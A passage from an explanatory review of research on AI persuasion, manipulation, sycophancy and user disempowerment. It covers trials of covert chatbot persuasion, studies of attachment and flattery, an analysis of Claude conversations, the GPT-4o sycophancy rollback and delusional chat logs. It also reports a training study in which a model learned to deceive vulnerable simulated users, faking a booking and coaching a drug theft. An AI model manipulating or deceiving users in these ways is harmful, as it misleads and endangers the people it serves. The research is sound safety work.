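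The researchers didn't ask participants whether they suspected an ulterior motive, but some mentioned one in their comments. In the money situations, 13% of people with the plain manipulative agent mentioned one, compared with 29% of people whose agent used tactics. In the emotional situations, it was under 10% for both. The tactics may have made the agent easier to spot without making it more effective, but with about 39 people in each group, the gap between 13% and 29% is only six people. Between 76% and 87% of people found the manipulative agents helpful, which Sabour and colleagues also take as a sign that people were unaware of the manipulation. This is weak evidence, because people can find an agent helpful and still suspect that it has an ulterior motive.

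Participants in this experiment risked no money, and they might have checked the advice more carefully if they had. But the researchers also excluded people whose health might have made the experiment distressing, and those people may be easier to manipulate.

Akbulut and colleagues, who found that counts of manipulative cues were a poor guide to influence, did add real stakes. Their participants stated an opinion on a topic in public policy, finance or health, talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and then decided whether to commit themselves in principle and whether to commit money. The model had a covert goal in two groups. It was instructed to use particular manipulative cues in one, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other. A control group turned over information cards that favoured one side, so the experiment measured what a conversation adds to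 one-sided reading. This is a stricter test than comparing a conversation with no information. The model did change beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that differed between topics and between the UK, the US and India. Some of the change may have come from sound arguments, so the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

In all these cases someone gave the model an aim. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models instructed to argue for a side with the same models left to talk naturally. The instructed models had a large and statistically significant effect on people's answers. The others had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. This is somewhat reassuring if Ruth's assistant leaned towards Northgate only because of its training, but a lean too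 small to matter in one conversation could still matter after forty.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

Larger studies have measured ordinary argument, where the AI system tries to persuade someone with facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. In the main experiment, the AI systems moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something unrelated. Randomly recruited members of the public moved people 4.7 points, top performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They then studied and practised against the AI system that had beaten them and reached 9.7 points,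 an improvement that could be due to chance.

The AI systems won by supplying more information. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems answered almost immediately with 294 words. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also describes sizeable effects on political behaviour, so the influence extends beyond survey answers.

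This may not all be persuasion in the sense of offering reasons that people can inspect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. A person can reject any of those claims but can hardly check them all in that time.

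### How much survives a month

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained. That is fairly durable for a single conversation, but it also implies a limit on slow influence, because earlier effects fade while new ones are added.

Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 1 point and that 40% of any shift remains after a month. With one such conversation a month, the total just after the latest one approaches

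1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points,

however many years it continues. With one a week, about 81% survives from each conversation to the next, and the ceiling is about 5 points. An agent that wants to move someone further has to push harder or more often, and both make it easier to notice. The calculation assumes that the same proportion fades every week and that the tenth repetition works as well as the first. If repetition wears thin, the ceiling is lower. If a changed opinion leads someone to new friends or new reading that supports it, there may be no ceiling.

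Giving models information about the user made little difference. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and political party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. However, an assistant with six months of Ruth's household accounts would know much more about her, including when she was short of money and what kept her awake.

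### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested gradual manipulation directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to use different versions of it for eight weeks. One group's version covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified version. A third group used the unmodified version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

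The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. If the covert effect kept growing at the same rate and never faded, it would take about 85 weeks to match one open conversation.

The chatbot always argued against the user's starting view, so the researchers could measure each person's movement away from that view, and shifts in opposite directions did not cancel out in this average.

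The average shift of 0.034 SD could mean that covert argument has little effect or that few people brought up the policy. Someone who used the chatbot only for recipes and spreadsheets received no covert argument but still counts in the group's average. If only one user in ten raised the topic and nobody else's views changed, the average shift among those who did would be 0.34 SD, nearly as large as the effect of the open conversation. If instead everyone raised it weekly, eight covert arguments together had less than a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

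The distinction matters a great deal for an assistant like Ruth's, because she asked about lenders again and again when she had a debt to pay. It hardly matters for estimating how much a provider could sway the public by slipping politics into a general chatbot, because people's ordinary habits determine how much of that content they see.

Fading explains only part of the gap. If covert arguments arrived evenly over the eight weeks and faded at the rate Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured, a little under half of their total effect would remain at the end. Correcting for this would roughly double the 0.034, but the result would still be a small fraction of 0.36.

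How to interpret the small effect also depends on whether users noticed the slant. People who notice a slant can discount it, so the small effect would then be evidence of healthy resistance. If hardly anyone noticed, the arguments were too rare or too weak to work even on people who weren't on guard. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, between 8% and 29% of people with a manipulative agent volunteered a suspicion after one sitting, which suggests that at least some users would notice over eight weeks. Trials of explicit warnings provide more direct evidence on this question.

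### How many people such a trial needs

The effect of 0.034 SD is also too small for a trial of this size to measure well. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,053 people, and the difference between two group averages would have a standard error of √(2/1053) = 0.044 SD before any adjustment, which is larger than the effect. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for each person's answers at the start would narrow it. If answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. Both intervals include zero and are far below 0.36, so the trial can show that the covert effect was much smaller than the open one, but not that there was a covert effect.

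The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in SDs. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from wanting to detect a real effect four times in five. For d = 0.034 this gives about 13,600 people per group, and for d = 0.36 about 120. Adjusting for earlier answers multiplies n by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's answers before and after.

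| Effect (SD) | No adjustment | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 10,200 | 4,900 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 560 |
| 0.36 | 120 | 90 | 44 |

These figures are for people who complete the trial, so a long trial has to recruit more to allow for dropouts. Very few universities could pay 27,000 people to use a chatbot for two months. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could easily find that many, and could run the trial without telling anyone. So the organisations best placed to detect such a small effect are the ones whose agents might be causing it.

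An effect of this size could still be harmful. Suppose a population is evenly split on a policy, and a provider's chatbot argues only with the opponents and changes the minds of 1% of them. Support rises to 50.5%, giving the policy a lead of one percentage point, enough to decide a close referendum. But this requires nearly everyone to use the same chatbot, and no rival chatbot to argue the other way. It also assumes that the estimate of 1 point is accurate, when the true figure could be zero.

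### A month of conversation with a relationship-seeking AI

An agent can also affect people without arguing for anything. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied whether people become attached to AI systems that behave as friends. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or subtracted to make it colder and more formal. At the warm end, the model joked, claimed experiences and feelings, and expressed interest in the relationship. The vector let the researchers vary the model's warmth in small steps, like doses in a drug trial, and participants couldn't easily change it through conversation.

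In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

After one session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet those who talked to them felt 10 points more understood and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also relied on the model more and told it more about themselves, though these two differences were under 3 points and only just statistically significant.

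Sadness at parting rose in every group over the month, and somewhat faster with the warm versions, while the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting, which psychologists also see in habits people keep up after they stop enjoying them. It may be an early sign of dependence, but most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and people can be sorry that something is ending without depending on it. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

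Developers usually collect ratings for training after short conversations, when warmth is most attractive, so the ratings overestimate how much people will like warmth a month later. Among 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour increased from year to year. The median 2025 model was on the warm side of the scale, at 0.28, where 1 was the warmest version in the trial. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a company that tunes its model for appeal will tend to reach a level of warmth that also produces attachment.

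None of this is manipulation by itself. A model that claims feelings it may not have comes close to manipulation under the trickery accounts, but it wasn't steering anyone towards a lender. Attachment matters mainly because it could make later steering more effective. The trial measured reliance partly by asking whether people acted on the model's advice and wanted to discuss their problems with it between sessions. Someone who does both gives an agent with a hidden aim more opportunities to steer them, and may check its claims less. Kirk and colleagues did not have the warm model recommend something bad at the end of the month, so the trial doesn't show whether attachment makes people easier to steer.

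### Three weeks of agreement

Flattery, too, can have effects that nobody argued for. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies of how taking personal problems to a flattering AI system affects people's other relationships. The longest study randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI system, or to none. Those with an AI system talked to it every other day for three weeks, for a total of ten or eleven conversations, and answered questions after each session, each week and at the end.

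The title gives the main result, that people came to find human company harder work and less rewarding. The comparison groups are the strongest part of the design. The group without AI shows how people's feelings about their relationships change over three weeks anyway, and the neutral and challenging versions help separate the effect of constant agreement from the effect of talking to a machine.

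A sycophantic chatbot doesn't have to criticise people's friends to make them less satisfied with those friendships. It may be enough that friends sometimes disagree, get bored or want to talk about themselves, and so seem worse by comparison. If so, a monitor that searched the transcripts for arguments against friendship would find nothing. The evidence is self-reported, and people can feel less satisfied with their friends for a few weeks without seeing less of them. Even so, a change in how someone feels about the people around her is more worrying than a small shift in her views on economic policy, because those people might tell her that her assistant's advice is odd.

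### Whether laboratory effects carry over

Velez and colleagues conclude from their trial that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had already worked on this problem in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory experiments measure only acceptance, since the researchers pay participants to receive the message. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimate a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This cost advantage is smaller than AI's lead over champion debaters would suggest.

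In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasion seen in laboratory experiments hasn't appeared in the real world at all. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this and then did worse than the polls had predicted, by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations using its models covered five operations, none of which had gained traction with a real audience.

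The polling argument is weak, because an election has many causes and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The advertisements also weren't conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The evidence about attention is more convincing. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million text messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents, or about one for every 86 messages. If each conversation moved a voter by 10 points and each message went to a different person, the average shift among everyone contacted would be about 0.12 points.

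Tadepalli cites another campaign, in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. He reads this as a sign of weakness, but an hour is several times longer than the laboratory conversations, so the few people who reply may be getting more exposure than any experiment has measured.

A personal assistant doesn't face this difficulty, because its users open it themselves, often every day. The dispute about elections therefore has little bearing on Ruth's case. Tadepalli restricts the argument to political and social media persuasion, and notes that an AI system controlling a platform could manipulate the platform's recommendations instead. The eight-week trial is more relevant because its participants were already using the chatbot, though they had few occasions to talk about the one economic policy at issue.

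### Political opinions and personal choices

The simplest interpretation of the eight-week result is that slow covert persuasion doesn't work very well. Other findings support this: models with a political lean but no instruction to persuade have no measurable effect in a single conversation, personal information adds little, and most of any shift fades within a month. Velez and colleagues also tested the kind of persuasion people worry about, in people's own conversations and over a period long enough for any benefit from repetition to appear.

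It is less certain that the same holds for trust, habits and purchases. The chatbot argued against views its users already held, which people usually defend, but Ruth had no view of Northgate before March. The trial also does not test sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with users' views instead of arguing against them.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters relied on the model 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, a much larger difference than the warm versions made. This gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in how much people disclosed grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. A trial about economic policy therefore used a kind of subject on which people come to rely on an AI system less than they do on personal ones. The model's access to earlier chats didn't affect how engaging, likeable or helpful people found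 it, which is evidence against the idea that memory alone creates a bond.

Eight weeks may also be too short, although someone can always ask for a longer trial. The objection has some force for attachment, which was still changing when Kirk and colleagues stopped after four weeks. It has less force for political argument, because the effect of each message fades. With steady weekly persuasion, the combined effect would level off, and it would have reached most of its maximum by the eighth week.

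Influence on a choice also doesn't have to last as long as influence on an opinion, which must persist until someone measures it or votes on it. Ruth signs for her loan once, so if her assistant sways her that afternoon in September, it doesn't matter that the effect would have faded by October. The single-sitting results are therefore the relevant ones, and in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, agents with hidden aims changed many more than 1 in 100 decisions. Six months of acquaintance could add the trust that makes Ruth accept the advice without looking further. The experiment used strangers and imaginary money, so it shows that people will follow a biased agent in a made-up choice, but not how many would do so with their own savings.

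None of these trials combined a hidden aim, a personal decision and several weeks of contact. Each participant in the long trials was also assigned a single AI system, so the trials did not test the effect of hearing the same advice from several. The gaps are partly due to ethics. Akbulut and colleagues regard it as indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and persuading volunteers to take out bad loans over six months would do so. Researchers could avoid this harm by having the agent favour one of several equally good options, such as three savings accounts with identical terms. If a third of people would choose the favoured account anyway, a trial would need about 1,400 people per group to detect a rise of 5 percentage points.

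## What records of real chatbot use show

Records of ordinary chatbot use show what AI systems do to people outside experiments, when no researcher has decided how the system will behave. They include harms that no ethics board would let a researcher cause. Outsiders can see only the records that providers choose to publish or the chats that people share themselves.

### A week of Claude conversations

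In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They studied disempowerment, which is broader than manipulation because it doesn't require a hidden aim. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, leads her to value judgements that aren't really hers, or leads her to act against her own values. An assistant could therefore disempower someone by writing every message in her divorce at her request. Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower, not whether it did.

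No researcher read the 1.5 million conversations. AI models did the reading, with a method based on an Anthropic privacy tool called Clio:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four things that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.
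3. The larger model wrote short descriptions of what the user and the assistant did.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers, with illustrative phrases in place of long quotations.

Anthropic gives approximate rates per conversation in its own summary of the study.

| Potential distortion of | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
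|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

If Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

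These rates depend on a classifier being right about very rare events. In the researchers' check of 50 conversations, its ratings matched one person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. But it gave the severe rating for beliefs to only about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it read. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be errors. A check of 50 conversations is too small to detect an error rate that low. The first filter also loses some real cases, since in a separate test it discarded about 12% of the conversations rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

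The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8% to 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, the most common use. The rate was about 1.2% for business and finance, which would include Ruth's sessions.

Claude distorted users' beliefs much more often by agreeing too readily than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. In some severe cases a user suspected that someone was following them, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user came back with a larger suspicion. Most conversations that distorted beliefs escalated in this way, while those in which users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages mostly stayed at the same level. One group of users had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

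Anthropic says these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for the verdicts and scripts and seldom push back. That may fairly describe the conversations the classifier flagged. But if an assistant quietly left out a credit union, the conversation would look accurate, the user would be satisfied, and the classifier would probably rate it "none".

### Why users approved, and why the rate rose

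When Claude's users give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, they share its text with Anthropic. The company keeps these conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them to look back to late 2024. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the following year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The timing of the increase fits the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. People also brought more personal subjects to Claude over the year, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users showed more signs of vulnerability, perhaps because they had become more willing to confide in an AI system. The rise may instead come from a change in who gives feedback. As models make fewer obvious mistakes,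 fewer people would send in complaints about broken code, so the same number of troubling conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, and couldn't do so from their data.

Users gave a higher proportion of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". But it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. A provider that relies on complaints will therefore hear about some bad actions but miss many false beliefs, because users who still hold them see no reason to complain.

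This evidence has weaknesses. Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down may not be typical, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. Still, if users found this kind of distortion obvious and unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower.

Developers often train assistants with a preference model, an AI system that scores replies in place of a person. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would favour disempowering ones. They had Claude write 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the preference model scored highest. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. Unlike users, who appeared to like these conversations, the preference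 model did not favour disempowering replies, but training an assistant with it would not have removed the behaviour either.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that reached all users on April 25, eight months before that week of Claude conversations. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

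The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it, but the test was poorly suited to finding the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to cause it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

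ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them noticed the flattery within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised virtually any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. AI experts and former technology executives also criticized the model. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had reached the same conclusion from its own monitoring. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

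OpenAI then said that it would treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its hands-on testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Its first explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". But the measures it promised are mostly checks before launch, and none involves following users for months afterwards.

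The correction was quick because the change had been sudden. Anyone who used ChatGPT on both Wednesday and Saturday could compare the two versions. If the same change had arrived in twenty small updates over a year, users would have had no clear earlier version to compare it with, and each A/B test would have shown a slightly more popular model. Restoring the old version did not help people who had quit a job or stopped a medication that weekend at the model's encouragement.

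### One transcript at a time

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts that were not linked by user, so they could not follow anyone over time.

Rates per conversation can't be converted into numbers of people without knowing how the affected conversations are spread across users. Suppose the average user has 500 conversations a year. The published severe rate for beliefs then implies an average of 0.38 severe conversations per user per year. If these are spread randomly across users, about 32% of users have at least one in a year. But if each affected user has 100, only about one user in 260 is affected, and that person is probably in serious trouble. The published rate is consistent with both situations, which call for very different remedies.

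The severity scale can also miss dependence that is spread over several conversations. For actions, "severe" means handing over many decisions in several areas of life, which few people do in one sitting. Someone who asks Claude about her job on Monday, her sister on Tuesday and her mortgage on Wednesday may produce three mild ratings. The rate of 1 in 6,000 probably misses many people who depend on Claude this way. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards are also limited because they work mainly on individual exchanges, and it suggests studying users over time.

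### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses records that follow individual people. It draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, others came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. Five people supplied only one conversation. Of the histories with dates, the shortest covers 346 days and the longest 1,006.

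Several of these records show changes that would not be visible in a single transcript. One person began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another wrote a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a recurring character. A third preserved the chatbot's personality by pasting the same ritual text into each new conversation, so the continuity did not depend on the provider's memory feature. One participant, who believed OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI systems, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

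The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots do in such conversations and had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply them to every message. It labeled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. It labeled over 70% of the chatbots' messages as showing some form of sycophancy, but this category is broad and includes restating what the user has said, which a good therapist also does. When the researchers checked a sample of the messages the model had flagged, they agreed with about two-thirds of its labels.

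After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance could keep people talking, or people who are already attached could write both more romantic messages and more messages altogether.

The sample can't show how common such cases are, because everyone in it had reported harm and the researchers left out histories without signs of delusion. Three people also supplied 57% of the messages. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers more people but can't show how common such cases are either. It found signs of delusions in 102 of 185 reports of harm, but nobody knows how many users had no harm to report.

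A later experiment shows how much selection can exaggerate a rate. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, selected stretches of these histories that contained harmful behaviour and had other models write new replies. The original chatbots had shown delusion-related behaviour in 86% of their replies, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 did so in 16%. Much of this apparent improvement comes from having chosen the worst moments, because GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed such behaviour in only 50% when the researchers ran it again. When they included 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%.

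GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot messages whose model Moore and colleagues could identify. OpenAI's withdrawn update lasted only a few days, and the dated histories each cover most of a year or more, so the update can explain only a small part of what happened. Some people still came to harm with GPT-4o after OpenAI went back to a version that flattered less.

A provider could estimate how common these spirals are by following a random sample of users. If one user in 10,000 went through one each year, a sample of 100,000 users would include about ten cases a year. No outside team could collect that many complete chat histories.

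### Memory on and memory off

Outsiders can still test one suspected cause of gradual influence, the memory an assistant builds up about its user. Just before the November 2026 US midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy ran such a test with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, and reported preliminary results on the CITP Blog. A browser extension asked ChatGPT the same political questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, given no information about which answers had used memory, then rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from Democratic to Republican.

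The repetition matters because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. It let the researchers compare the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers under the same setting. The gap between answers with and without memory was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote, and memory didn't change its tone or the political lean of its sources. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

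A single user would find this lean almost impossible to notice. The answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time, but at least a point further away 14% of the time. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a repeat with 167 users a week after the election. Memory again changed the answers by more than chance would explain, but the lean towards the user's party was slightly smaller, at 0.08 standard deviations, and this time could have been due to chance.

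The design is strong because each person serves as their own comparison, so differences between Democrats' and Republicans' questions can't produce the result. But the audit may understate personalisation as a whole, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. It also measured only ChatGPT's answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

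Ruth could use the same method by asking about lenders several times with memory on and several times with it off. If Northgate came first only with memory on, something in her six months of chats would be responsible. If it came first either way, the cause could be the model's training or an instruction from the provider, and she couldn't tell which from this comparison.

### Cause, intent and what happened next

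Even whole chat histories can't settle what caused a change, because something unrecorded may have affected both the user and the chatbot. But Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how long each side's apparent influence lasts. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on its own later ones, which suggests that a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. But in every case, a message lost half its influence within three turns. These estimates therefore describe how a conversation keeps itself going, but give little information about what builds up between conversations over a year.

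Providers could get better evidence by keeping users in their existing A/B tests for months. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI could also have asked people a few weeks later what they had decided and whether they still agreed with the decision.

Transcripts are even weaker evidence of intent. Nobody could have told from GPT-4o's flattery whether OpenAI had asked for it or had misjudged a reward, and the public knows only because OpenAI described its training. Some instructions also don't appear in the visible conversation. The files that ChatGPT users can download mark certain messages, typically system instructions and background context, as hidden. Moore and colleagues left these out of their analysis, although they note that hidden messages can influence the replies. If Ruth's provider had told her assistant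 to favour Northgate, the instruction would probably be in a hidden message or missing from her download.

Chat records leave out most of what users do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. They consider these figures probable minimums, because a user is counted only if they mention the consequences in the same conversation. For some of the 19 people in the Stanford study, interviews and journalists' reporting confirmed the events in the logs, but the researchers had no medical diagnoses. Ruth would leave no trace of either sort, because she signs her loan on Northgate's website and can't tell her assistant that she overpaid by $400 when she doesn't know it.

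## Simulated users and long conversations

Researchers can avoid the gaps in chat records and the ethical limits on trials by having an AI system play the user. A simulated user can relapse or develop a delusion without anyone being harmed, and researchers can rerun the conversation with one detail changed. Mitchell and colleagues add that researchers can use simulations to explore risks that have not yet appeared in real use.

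### Training a model on simulated approval

If a system can earn more approval by influencing its users, training on approval may teach it to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. They repeated the following loop until the ratings levelled off:

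1. The model replied to simulated users in situations written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There were about 130,000 situations, so none came up twice.
2. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and the worst-rated sixteenth, as stand-ins for thumbs up and thumbs down.
4. They trained the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and started again with the new version.

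They used four settings, and at first every simulated user in them gave high ratings to some kind of harmful reply.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a habit such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails | To pretend that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
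| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit proposed taking medicines from work and selling them. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. GPT-4o-mini judged most of the transcripts, but the simulation itself recorded whether a user went on to do the harmful thing.

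### The vulnerable 2%

Not all real users of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in their therapy setting into "gameable" ones, who rewarded such encouragement, and others, who preferred sound advice. Notes about each user, like those an assistant keeps in its memory, described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while advising everyone else properly. It could treat two users differently in this way even when their notes differed only in character traits.

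The model could learn which users were gameable without reading that they were gullible. In one variation, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the difference even faster. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages and notes, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the rest. A provider could therefore still have this problem after deleting every note about vulnerability from its assistant's memory.

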